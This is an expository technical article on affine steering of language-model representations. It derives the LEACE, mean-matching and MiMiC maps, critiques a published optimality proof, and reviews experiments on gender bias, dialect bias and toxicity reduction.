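# MiMiC and Affine Steering: Changing a Concept in a Language Model's Representations by Matching Means and Covariances

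## From erasing a concept to steering toward one

Affine steering changes what a language model writes, or what a classifier built on top of it predicts, by editing the vectors of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. The model's parameters stay the same. An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, so the edit takes little computation and is simple enough to prove theorems about. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) asked which affine map turns the vectors for one kind of text, such as toxic comments, into those for another kind while changing them as little as possible. If only the two groups' averages have to match, the best map adds the difference between them. To also match how the groups spread around their averages, they derived a second map, which they named MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals).

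Both answers use mathematics that researchers originally developed for concept erasure. Concept erasure changes representations so that a classifier of a given kind can no longer predict a property, such as gender, from them.

### Representations and their statistics

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of $D$ numbers, called a representation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, $D$ is 768. Models of this type process text from left to right, so the vector at the last token can depend on the entire text, and Singh and colleagues mostly use that vector to represent the text.

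A concept here is a yes-or-no property of a text. Labelling many texts as toxic or not toxic splits their representations into two classes, each a cloud of points in $D$-dimensional space. Steering changes one class, the source class, to resemble the other, the target class.

Two statistics summarise each cloud. The class mean $\mu_s$ (or $\mu_t$ for the target) is the average of each coordinate, and marks the centre of the cloud. The class covariance,

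$$\Sigma_s=\mathbb{E}\big[(H-\mu_s)(H-\mu_s)^\top \mid \text{source}\big],$$

where $H$ is the representation of a randomly drawn text, is a $D\times D$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together. For any direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top\Sigma_s u$ is the variance of the class along $u$, so the table records how wide the cloud is in every direction and how it tilts. It is also much larger than the mean: with $D=768$, a covariance has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate.

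Simple classifiers can often recover a concept from these vectors. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of Meta's LLaMA-7B model to separate true answers from false ones. The best classifier used vectors from a single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens) and was right on 83.3% of held-out cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, still beat chance, so the information does not all lie along one direction.

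### Guardedness and equal means

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines what it means for erasure to succeed. Representations are guarded against a concept, with respect to a family of classifiers, if no classifier in the family predicts the concept better than a classifier that ignores the representation. Affine guardedness is the case where the family contains the linear classifiers, which compute a score $\beta^\top h+\alpha$ from a representation $h$, and where "better" means a lower average loss under a convex loss function such as squared error.

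Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this condition holds exactly when the two class means are equal. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score at the class mean. For a convex loss, the average loss over the class is therefore at least the loss at that mean, by Jensen's inequality. So a linear classifier can do no better on the real data than it would if every point sat at its class mean. If the means are equal, the classifier would then give every point the same score, so it can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, the score along $\mu_t-\mu_s$ is higher on average in the target class, and a small weight on that score, with a suitable offset, brings the loss below that of any constant guess.

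Affine guardedness still leaves some ways to tell the classes apart. Suppose that every target point lies at 0 on a number line, while 90% of the source points lie at 1 and the other 10% at −9. Both means are 0, so affine guardedness holds. Yet a random source point lies above a random target point 90% of the time, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies most points correctly, and squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that even when the means are equal, a predictor may still rank examples successfully, and a nonlinear predictor may still succeed. They add that practitioners estimate the means from a sample, and means that are equal on that sample may not be equal on new data.

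Ravfogel and colleagues found another way that information about a concept can leak. They placed four clusters in the four quadrants of a plane so that no linear classifier could predict a binary concept from the points. A linear model with four output classes can still predict the quadrant, which determines the concept.

### LEACE: the smallest change that erases

Guardedness alone is too easy to satisfy. A function that sends every representation to the zero vector makes both class means zero, and so guards against this concept and every other one, but it throws away everything else in the text too. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the affine map that equalises the means while moving the representations as little as possible:

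$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H-(WH+b)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W\mu_s+b=W\mu_t+b.$$

The solution is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Write $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of all representations together, $\Sigma_{HC}$ for the covariance between the representation and the 0-or-1 concept label, and $^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. With the whitening matrix $V=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$,

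$$W^\star=I-V^{+}PV,\qquad b^\star=\mu-W^\star\mu,\qquad P=(V\Sigma_{HC})(V\Sigma_{HC})^{+}.$$

This follows the theorem as stated in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues' version uses inconsistent notation for the whitening matrix.

The map works in three steps. Subtracting $\mu$ and multiplying by $V$ whitens the data: it stretches and squeezes the combined cloud until its variance is the same in every direction. The matrix $P$ then picks out the concept direction in the whitened space, and LEACE removes each point's component along it. Multiplying by $V^{+}$ and adding $\mu$ back undoes the whitening. For a binary concept $\Sigma_{HC}$ is just a multiple of the mean difference $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$, so the map removes a single direction however large $D$ is. When $\Sigma$ is invertible the whole procedure reduces to

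$$h\ \mapsto\ h-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Every point moves along $\delta$, but $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which usually points elsewhere, determines how far.

A small example shows the benefit of whitening. Suppose two equally common classes in the plane have means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Overall, the first coordinate has variance 5, the second has variance 3, and their covariance is 3. Projecting straight along the mean difference sets every point's first coordinate to 0, with a mean squared change of 5. LEACE instead sets the first coordinate equal to the second. This also makes the class means coincide, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but the mean squared change is only 2. The change is smaller because LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict, which is unrelated to the concept.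 Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the simpler projection, a common method for removing a concept, agrees with LEACE when the representations already have zero mean and identity covariance, which is not the case in this example.

### Why erasure does not make a model less toxic

Erasure suits tasks where the output should not depend on the concept. For example, users of a classifier that predicts someone's profession from a short biography may not want its predictions to depend on gender, and erasing gender from the representation serves that purpose. However, He and colleagues prove that when the concept and the task are statistically associated, an erased representation that keeps any linear signal about the task must leave the concept linearly readable among examples with the same task label. One of their examples is chest X-rays, where chest tubes are associated with a diagnosis of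 collapsed lung.

Toxicity is a different kind of problem, because the goal is to make the model favor non-toxic text. Singh and colleagues argue that erasing the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text from a model's representations does not make it more inclined to write non-toxic text, and might even make it write toxic text more often. LEACE, for example, keeps the overall mean fixed and moves both class means to it, which shifts toxic representations toward the non-toxic ones and non-toxic representations toward the toxic ones. The second shift can only do harm in a model that already wrote mostly inoffensive text.

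Singh and colleagues present this as a possibility but do not test it by erasing toxicity and measuring the result. Later work supports the premise indirectly. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a series of models trained on increasing amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it classified toxicity better and represented it in a less entangled way. They initially wrote more toxic text but were easier to detoxify afterwards, although too much toxic data could reduce this advantage. This finding concerns training data rather than erasure, but it suggests that a detoxification method can use a clear internal distinction. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports a steering experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. After steering, the model could still answer questions about toxic concepts coherently, apart from some specific toxic words that the intervention garbled.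 The evidence is a set of example prompts, so it shows only that less toxic writing and knowledge of toxicity can coexist.

### Steering vectors before 2024

Researchers were already steering models by simple addition. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence when added to its hidden states. They called this a steering vector, and for most sentences they found one that worked almost perfectly. To change a sentence's sentiment, they computed the average steering vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and business reviews. They subtracted the source sentiment's average from the target's, multiplied the difference by a strength $\lambda$, and added the result to the sentence's steering vector. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1,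 "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". Larger strengths often damaged fluency and made the model repeat itself.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to truthfulness, shifting the outputs of selected attention heads while LLaMA-7B wrote its answers. They compared several directions for the shift, each at its own best strength, on a score that multiplies how often answers are truthful by how often they are informative. The unedited model scored 30.5%, and a random direction scored 31.2%. The linear classifier's direction scored 34.8%, and the difference between the true and false means scored 42.3%. The mean difference also disturbed the model's next-word predictions more than the classifier's direction did. Li and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads by trial, and wrote that they had no theoretical argument for the best values.

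By 2023, there was good evidence that adding a mean difference could work, but little explanation of why. A post by the research group EleutherAI gave a partial explanation. Suppose a model relies on a linear predictor of the concept, and an outsider cannot observe that predictor. If the predictor beats a constant guess on the outsider's labels, its score must rise along the mean difference. Along any other direction, the score of some predictor that meets the same condition falls. The mean difference is therefore the safest direction in the worst case. This argument determines the direction of the shift but not its length. It also does not establish whether a shift is the right kind of edit, since an affine map could also rotate or stretch the representations.

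### The steering function and its gate

To settle that question Singh and colleagues needed to say what a steering map may do. LEACE applies one affine map to every representation. Their affine steering function edits the source class only:

$$s(h)=\begin{cases}Wh+b & \text{if the text belongs to the source class}\\ h & \text{if it belongs to the target class.}\end{cases}$$

The steering problem keeps both requirements of the erasure problem, that the class means be equal after the edit and that the mean squared change be as small as possible. Because the target class is left unchanged, the source class's mean must move to the target's mean. The steered representations are therefore also affinely guarded, but their shared class mean is the target's instead of a point between the two original means.

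EleutherAI worked out the least-squares eraser for the case where the label of every example is known. With equally common classes, it shifts each class half of the mean difference toward the other, for a mean squared change of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$. The one-sided change, which moves the source class the full distance and leaves the target class in place, has a mean squared change of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2$, twice as large.

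The definition also assumes that each text's class is known. The data used to fit $W$ and $b$ is labelled, but the text a model is generating is not. In practice, a steering function therefore needs a gate, a rule that decides from the representation whether to apply the edit. Singh and colleagues used a small neural network for this in some experiments and the distance to the two class means in others. A toxic representation that the gate fails to detect is left unedited, while a harmless one that it misclassifies as toxic can be shifted well past the centre of its own class.

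*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a detoxification method that has no gate. It steers every representation from toxic to non-toxic, so it doesn't need to predict which ones are toxic. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, constant steering reduced toxicity more reliably than deciding at each token whether to steer, although deciding once for the whole input worked about as well on Gemma.

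A less obvious drawback of gates is that an edit depending on the label carries information about it. EleutherAI noticed this in its eraser that uses known labels. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the erased data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data, even though no linear information about it remained. EleutherAI expected this to be less of a danger for a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

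## The two optimal steering maps

If the gate is perfect, only source-class representations move, so the steering problem is to find the affine map that matches them to the target class with the smallest mean squared change. Singh and colleagues solved this problem twice, first requiring only that the means match and then requiring that the covariances match as well. The mean squared changes below are averages over the source class. Averaging over all texts would multiply them by the same fraction, since target-class representations don't move, and the best map would be the same.

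### Matching the means

For a source representation $H$, let $X=H-\mu_s$ be its deviation from the class mean, and let $\delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$. Equal means require $b=\mu_t-W\mu_s$. The steered representation is then $\mu_t+WX$, and the change is $\delta+(W-I)X$. Since $X$ averages to zero, the cross term in the square vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta+(W-I)X\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big[(W-I)\,\Sigma_s\,(W-I)^\top\big],$$

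where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term does not depend on $W$. The second is a total variance, so it is never negative, and $W=I$ makes it zero. The best map therefore adds $b=\mu_t-\mu_s$ to every source representation. This is mean matching, Proposition 4.1 in Singh and colleagues' paper.

The second term is zero exactly when $W\Sigma_s=\Sigma_s$. If $\Sigma_s$ has full rank, meaning that the source class varies in every direction, the only solution is $W=I$. Otherwise, $W$ can change the directions in which the class does not vary in any way without affecting the source points. Singh and colleagues write these solutions as $I+(I-P)M$, where $P$ projects onto the directions with variance and $M$ is arbitrary. The factors should be in the other order, $I+M(I-P)$, but this slip does not affect the main result.

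Nonlinear maps can't do better, because the average squared length of the changes is always at least the squared length of the average change, which is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ for any function that moves the mean by $\delta$.

The proposition also determines the length of the shift, which the earlier worst-case argument for the mean difference did not. However, the shift is optimal for meeting a requirement on averages, and meeting it may not change a model's output as intended. In Subramani and colleagues' sentiment example, adding the full mean difference left the sentence unchanged.

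The eraser for known labels is a similar result from about the same time, and it also shifts representations along the mean difference. Nora Belrose derived it in a post for EleutherAI, *Least-squares concept erasure with oracle concept labels* (2023), by using regression to predict the representation from the label and subtracting the part that the label predicts. Belrose also proved that the edit is the smallest possible under every squared length that comes from an inner product, so it does not depend on how the coordinates are scaled or combined. The same holds for mean matching, but not in general for MiMiC.

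### Matching the covariances as well

Mean matching moves the source cloud without changing its shape. If the source class is wide where the target class is narrow, it stays wide, and a nonlinear classifier can use the difference. Proposition 4.2 therefore adds a second requirement: the covariance of the steered source class, $W\Sigma_sW^\top$, must equal $\Sigma_t$. When both covariances have full rank, the solution is MiMiC:

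$$W=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},\qquad b=\mu_t-W\mu_s.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root, the one symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$.

In one dimension, $W$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so MiMiC rescales each point's deviation from the source mean and adds the result to the target mean. In higher dimensions, $W$ is symmetric and positive definite, so it stretches or shrinks the cloud along $D$ perpendicular axes without rotating or flipping it. If the two covariances are equal, $W$ is the identity and MiMiC reduces to mean matching, as Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*.

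Substitution confirms that the formula meets the new requirement. In the product $W\Sigma_sW$ the inner factors $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\Sigma_s\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ cancel, the two square roots in the middle multiply to $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, and the outer factors reduce this to $\Sigma_t$. Whether MiMiC is also the cheapest such map depends on the cost. Expanding the earlier expression with $W\Sigma_sW^\top=\Sigma_t$ gives

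$$\text{cost}(W)=\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_s+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_t-2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$

Only the last term depends on $W$, so the best map is the one with the largest $\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma_s)$.

### A gap in the published proof

Singh and colleagues do not make this comparison in their appendix. They treat the problem as convex, check that the formula satisfies the covariance requirement, and conclude that no other matrix does, which would make the objective "actually irrelevant". The formula is correct, but the problem is not convex, and other matrices also satisfy the requirement.

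The problem is not convex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two allowed solutions is also allowed. Here, if $W$ satisfies $W\Sigma_sW^\top=\Sigma_t$, then so does $-W$, but their midpoint is the zero matrix, which violates the requirement because it collapses the whole class to a point. Singh and colleagues show that $W\Sigma_sW^\top$ is a convex function of $W$. That would make the set of allowed solutions convex if the requirement were an upper bound on the covariance, but an equation in a convex function generally does not define a convex set.

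The requirement does not determine $W$ either. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, recall that two square matrices $M$ and $N$ satisfy $MM^\top=NN^\top$ exactly when $N=MU$ for some orthogonal $U$, that is, a rotation or reflection (their version covers complex matrices too). Taking $N=W\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ and $M=\Sigma_t^{1/2}$ shows that the matrices that meet the requirement are exactly

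$$W=\Sigma_t^{1/2}\,U\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2},\qquad U\text{ orthogonal}.$$

For $D=768$, $W$ has 589,824 entries and the requirement imposes 295,296 conditions on them, which leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom. Some of the other solutions are also useful. Setting $U=I$ whitens the source class and then gives it the target's covariance. *Subspace Detours* (2019) describes another, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map $L_tL_s^{-1}$, where $L_s$ and $L_t$ are lower-triangular matrices with $L_sL_s^\top=\Sigma_s$ and $L_tL_t^\top=\Sigma_t$. This map adjusts one coordinate at a time, so its result can depend on the order of the coordinates.

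The appendix contains part of what is needed to fix this. Its condition for a stationary point is $Z^\top+Z=I-W^{-1}$, where $Z$ is a matrix of multipliers. The left-hand side is symmetric, so any optimal $W$ must be symmetric too. But several symmetric matrices can satisfy the covariance requirement, and some of them are far from optimal.

A short argument completes the proof. Let $W$ be the MiMiC matrix, and let $Y$ be any other random vector with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_t$, obtained from $X$ in any way at all. Since $W$ is positive definite,

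$$0\le\lVert W^{1/2}X-W^{-1/2}Y\rVert^2=X^\top WX-2X^\top Y+Y^\top W^{-1}Y.$$

Averaging, and using $\Sigma_t=W\Sigma_sW$, gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[X^\top Y]\le\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma_s)+\mathrm{Tr}(W^{-1}\Sigma_t)=2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$

Replacing $X$ by $Y$ and shifting the mean gives an expected squared change of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_s+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_t-2\,\mathbb{E}[X^\top Y]$. This is smallest when $Y=WX$, and only then. The argument proves more than the proposition states, because $Y$ could come from a nonlinear function. MiMiC therefore makes the smallest expected squared change of all maps that give the source class the target's mean and covariance. Bhatia and colleagues prove the same minimum by a different route, and credit it to Olkin and Pukelsheim and to Dowson and Landau.

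### An example in two dimensions

Take two equally common classes with

$$\mu_s=(0,0),\quad \mu_t=(3,0),\quad \Sigma_s=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source cloud is wide, and the target cloud, three units to the right, is tall. The product $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ is 4 times the identity, so the MiMiC matrix is diagonal with entries ½ and 2, and $b=(3,0)$. The matrix halves horizontal deviations from the mean and doubles vertical ones. A 90-degree rotation followed by the same shift also matches the target mean and covariance exactly.

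| Map | (2, 1) goes to | Source mean afterwards | Source variances afterwards | Mean squared change in source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 0 and 1 | 6.25 |
| Mean matching | (5, 1) | (3, 0) | 4 and 1 | 9 |
| MiMiC | (4, 2) | (3, 0) | 1 and 4 | 11 |
| Rotation and shift | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | 1 and 4 | 19 |

LEACE sets every point's first coordinate to 1.5, halfway between the classes. It moves the source class least, but it also moves the target class, by a mean squared distance of 3.25. MiMiC matches the covariance as well as the mean, and this adds only 2 to the mean squared distance that mean matching moves the source class. The rotation moves the point (2, 1) by just one unit, but its mean squared distance over the whole class is 19 because it sends many other points to the far side of the cloud.

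The example also has four diagonal matrices that satisfy the covariance requirement, with entries ±½ and ±2. All four are symmetric, so they pass the stationarity test in Singh and colleagues' appendix, but their objective values are 11, 19, 19 and 27. MiMiC uses the matrix with the lowest value, so identifying it requires the objective, which the appendix sets aside.

The gate matters here as well, because either map would shift the target class if applied to it by mistake. MiMiC would move the class's mean from (3, 0) to (4.5, 0) and raise its vertical variance from 4 to 16. Mean matching would move the mean further, to (6, 0), but leave the variances unchanged.

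### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one probability distribution into another while moving points as little as possible on average. When movement is measured by squared distance, the problem rarely has an explicit solution, but it does have one for Gaussian distributions. An affine map sends a Gaussian to a Gaussian, and the mean and covariance determine a Gaussian. If both classes are Gaussian, matching these two moments with an affine map therefore reproduces the whole target distribution, and MiMiC does this with the smallest possible average squared distance. Singh and colleagues credit this transport map to Knott and Smith (1984).

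The least-squares result needs only finite second moments and full-rank covariances, so the distributions need not be Gaussian. Gaintseva and colleagues describe Singh and colleagues' method as aligning distributions "under Gaussian assumptions", which is reasonable as a description of when MiMiC aligns the whole distribution.

The two results differ when the classes are not Gaussian. Suppose that a one-dimensional source class takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, while the target class is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The means and variances match, so MiMiC changes nothing, and the source class still has only two values. Full transport would have to spread those points along the line, so its transport cost would be greater than zero. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) reports Gelbrich's result that the transport cost between two Gaussians is a lower bound on the transport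 cost between any two distributions with the same means and covariances. MiMiC's transport cost equals that bound, so it never exceeds that of full transport, but the steered source class may not match the target distribution.

Gelbrich's result also covers elliptical distributions, whose densities are constant on ellipsoids. If both classes are affine images of the same spherically symmetric distribution, MiMiC again matches their entire distributions. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model's representations cannot be exactly Gaussian, because the set of texts is countable and the representations are therefore discrete. The same reasoning applies to elliptical distributions.

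*Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018) shows that an invertible source covariance guarantees that the Gaussian transport map exists and is unique. Without invertibility, it may be impossible to match the target covariance, because an affine map cannot raise the rank of the source covariance. Whether an optimal map exists can then depend on the direction of steering. *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) shows that for two Gaussians with rank-deficient covariances, one always exists in at least one of the two directions. A covariance estimated from $n$ texts has rank at most $n-1$, so with $D=768$ each class needs at least 769 labelled texts before both sample covariances can have full rank, a minimum that mean matching does not have.

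### Bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues prove one more property of MiMiC, about how representations cluster. The idea comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which studied word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) after two methods had reduced their gender bias. One of the methods removed each neutral word's component along a gender direction. "Nurse" was then no closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without using the labels. After this method, the clusters still matched gender for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered gender for 88.9% of 4,000 others.

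They proposed measuring such bias by the percentage of male- or female-biased words among a word's $k$ nearest neighbours. Singh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that clusters can survive affine guardedness. The evidence is indirect, because removing a gender direction estimated from ten word pairs does not guarantee that the classes have equal means.

For their theorem, Singh and colleagues replace the local measure with an average over whole classes. Let $S$ and $S'$ be independent draws from the source class and $T$ an independent draw from the target class. The expected bias by neighbours is

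$$\mathcal{B}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\lVert S-S'\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert S-T\rVert^2\Big|.$$

It is zero when two members of the source class are on average as far apart, in squared distance, as a member of each class. For independent vectors, the mean squared distance is the squared distance between their means plus the traces of their covariances. The first expectation is therefore $2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_s$, the second is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_s+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_t$, and

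$$\mathcal{B}=\big|\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_s-\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_t-\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\big|.$$

After MiMiC, the source class has the target's mean and covariance, so the traces cancel, $\delta$ is zero, and $\mathcal{B}=0$. This is Proposition 4.3, and it holds for any distribution that meets the conditions for MiMiC.

The guarantee is weak, though, because the formula uses only the trace of each covariance. Equal means and equal traces therefore make $\mathcal{B}$ zero. In the two-dimensional example both traces are 5, so mean matching alone reduces $\mathcal{B}$ from 9 to 0, even though the source cloud is still wide and the target cloud still tall. If the classes are Gaussian, a quadratic classifier that labels a point as source when its horizontal distance from the common mean exceeds its vertical distance is right about 70% of the time. $\mathcal{B}$ can even be zero when the means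 differ, if the source class is more spread out by exactly the right amount.

MiMiC matches both the means and the covariances of the two classes, so every quadratic score, not just every linear one, has the same average in both. By Jensen's inequality, as in the argument for affine guardedness, no quadratic classifier can then achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. Matching only the means does not guarantee this, as the example shows.

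Neither property guarantees much about a point's nearest neighbours. For example, the source class could form four tight clusters at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle, with the target class in four equally tight clusters halfway between them. The means and covariances would already match, so MiMiC would leave every point where it is and $\mathcal{B}$ would be zero, but each point's nearest neighbours would all belong to its own class. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias after steering, so they measured the neighbours directly.

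## Experiments on gender bias, dialect bias and toxicity

In *MiMiC*, the preprint that became *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) tested the two maps on three tasks: predicting professions without gender bias, predicting sentiment without dialect bias, and generating less toxic text. They revised the numbers for the two bias tasks before publication. Singh's master's thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (2025), reproduces the revised results and adds a few settings. The experiments use BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 2 (2023), all several generations behind current models.

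### Gender bias in predicting professions

The gender experiment uses Bios, a dataset of short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender (male or female) and one of 28 professions. A language model turns each biography into a vector, and a logistic regression (a linear classifier) predicts the profession from that vector. For Llama 2, Singh first reduced the vectors to 768 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The experiment therefore avoids the harder problem of estimating covariances for the full vectors of 4,096 numbers. If a covariance matrix still lacked full rank, Singh added a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible.

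Singh and colleagues steered the male biographies toward the female class, though preliminary experiments suggested that the choice of direction mattered little. To decide which biographies to steer, they used a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units as a gate. It predicted gender correctly for 96.8% of held-out biographies, so roughly one in 30 was steered when it shouldn't have been, or left unchanged when it should have been steered. They trained the profession classifier after steering, which let it adapt to the edited vectors.

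To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier recognises men and women who really have a given profession. If $Y$ is the true profession and $\hat Y$ the predicted one, the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap for profession $y$, and its root mean square (RMS) over all $K=28$ professions, are

$$\text{gap}(y)=P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{source})-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{target}),\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\text{gap}(y)^2}.$$

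The RMS gap counts every profession equally, however rare, and gives large gaps more weight because it squares them. An RMS gap of 0.094 could mean a difference of 9.4 percentage points in every profession, or 50 points in one profession and none in the other 27.

The table gives the RMS gap for each model and method, with the accuracy of the profession classifier in brackets.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean matching | MiMiC |
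|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

MiMiC reduced the gap most in all three models, by 40% in BERT, 58% in GPT-2 and 41% in Llama 2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Mean matching did about as well as LEACE, as expected, since both methods only equalize the class means. Mean matching barely changed the gap in Llama 2.

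Matching the mean representations of men and women can still leave a TPR gap, because affine guardedness compares all men with all women, while the TPR gap compares men and women in the same profession. Gender and profession are associated in Bios, so by He and colleagues' theorem a linear classifier can still predict gender among people with the same profession. Matching the overall covariances does not guarantee equality between men and women within a profession either, so the theorems do not explain MiMiC's advantage here.

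In the preprint, MiMiC also had the smallest gap for every model, but the effects differed in size. Llama 2's gap was 0.213 before editing, and mean matching reduced it by 31% instead of 3%. For BERT, MiMiC lowered accuracy by 3.8 points instead of 1.4. Neither set of results has error bars, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any single improvement.

The comparison also included a method by Xian, Yin and Zhao that adjusts the classifier's outputs after training. Its BERT results (a gap of 0.146 and an accuracy of 74.2%) are the same in the preprint and the thesis, although every other BERT figure changed. They may therefore come from the older set-up, which would make the comparison with MiMiC unreliable.

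To measure bias by neighbours directly, Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, shared its gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did. Singh and colleagues treat 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies describe men. Two random biographies would share a gender 50.1% of the time, but the result is close to that too. Neighbours shared gender more often after mean matching than after MiMiC. This difference is the clearest sign in the gender experiment that matching covariances changes the local arrangement of the points as well as the class averages. However, 128 was the largest neighbourhood tested, and any remaining clusters would show up most clearly in smaller neighbourhoods.

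### Dialect bias in predicting sentiment

The dialect experiment varies how strongly the concept is linked to the task. It uses Llama 2 representations of tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), with sentiment labels derived from emojis. Every subset of the data has equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and equal numbers with each sentiment. Only the share of AAE tweets that are positive changes, from 50% to 95%. At 95%, only 5% of the SAE tweets are positive, so a classifier could score 95% by looking at dialect alone. Singh and colleagues steered the SAE tweets toward the AAE class and then measured the gap and accuracy of a sentiment classifier. These are the revised figures for five of the ten subsets, again with accuracy in brackets:

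| Positive share of AAE tweets | No edit | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 (84.5%) | 0.047 (84.5%) | 0.048 (83.8%) |
| 70% | 0.113 (86.3%) | 0.024 (79.9%) | 0.030 (79.8%) |
| 80% | 0.134 (88.1%) | 0.021 (73.6%) | 0.041 (73.4%) |
| 90% | 0.165 (89.8%) | 0.043 (69.5%) | 0.038 (68.7%) |
| 95% | 0.193 (90.7%) | 0.069 (64.7%) | 0.086 (64.7%) |

Singh writes that steering completely removes the link between the skew in the data and the classifier's bias, with a moderate effect on accuracy. The gap shows no upward trend up to a skew of 90%, but at 95% both maps leave their largest gaps. Mean matching leaves more than a third of the unedited gap, and MiMiC leaves almost half. At this skew, accuracy also falls by 26 points, to 64.7%, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

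The thesis text gives different accuracies from its table. It reports a fall from 75.9% to 75.1% in the balanced subset, and to 63.5% at 95%, which matches the table in the preprint. In that table, accuracy before steering at 95% was 91.0%, so the drop was 27 points, but it looks like about 12 in the text, which starts from the balanced subset. The statement about the gap also fits the preprint better. There, the unedited gap rose from 0.132 to 0.585, while the gap after steering stayed between 0.05 and 0.125 with no upward trend. Singh and colleagues seem to have updated the table but not the sentences describing it.

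Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the edit is meant to stop the classifier from using dialect as a cue. The balanced subset, where dialect carries no information about sentiment, gives a rough estimate of this loss. The unedited classifier scores 84.5% there, so if steering removed only the dialect cue, accuracy at 95% skew should fall from 90.7% to about 84.5%, a loss of 6 points. The other 20 points of the loss suggest that steering also removed information about sentiment.

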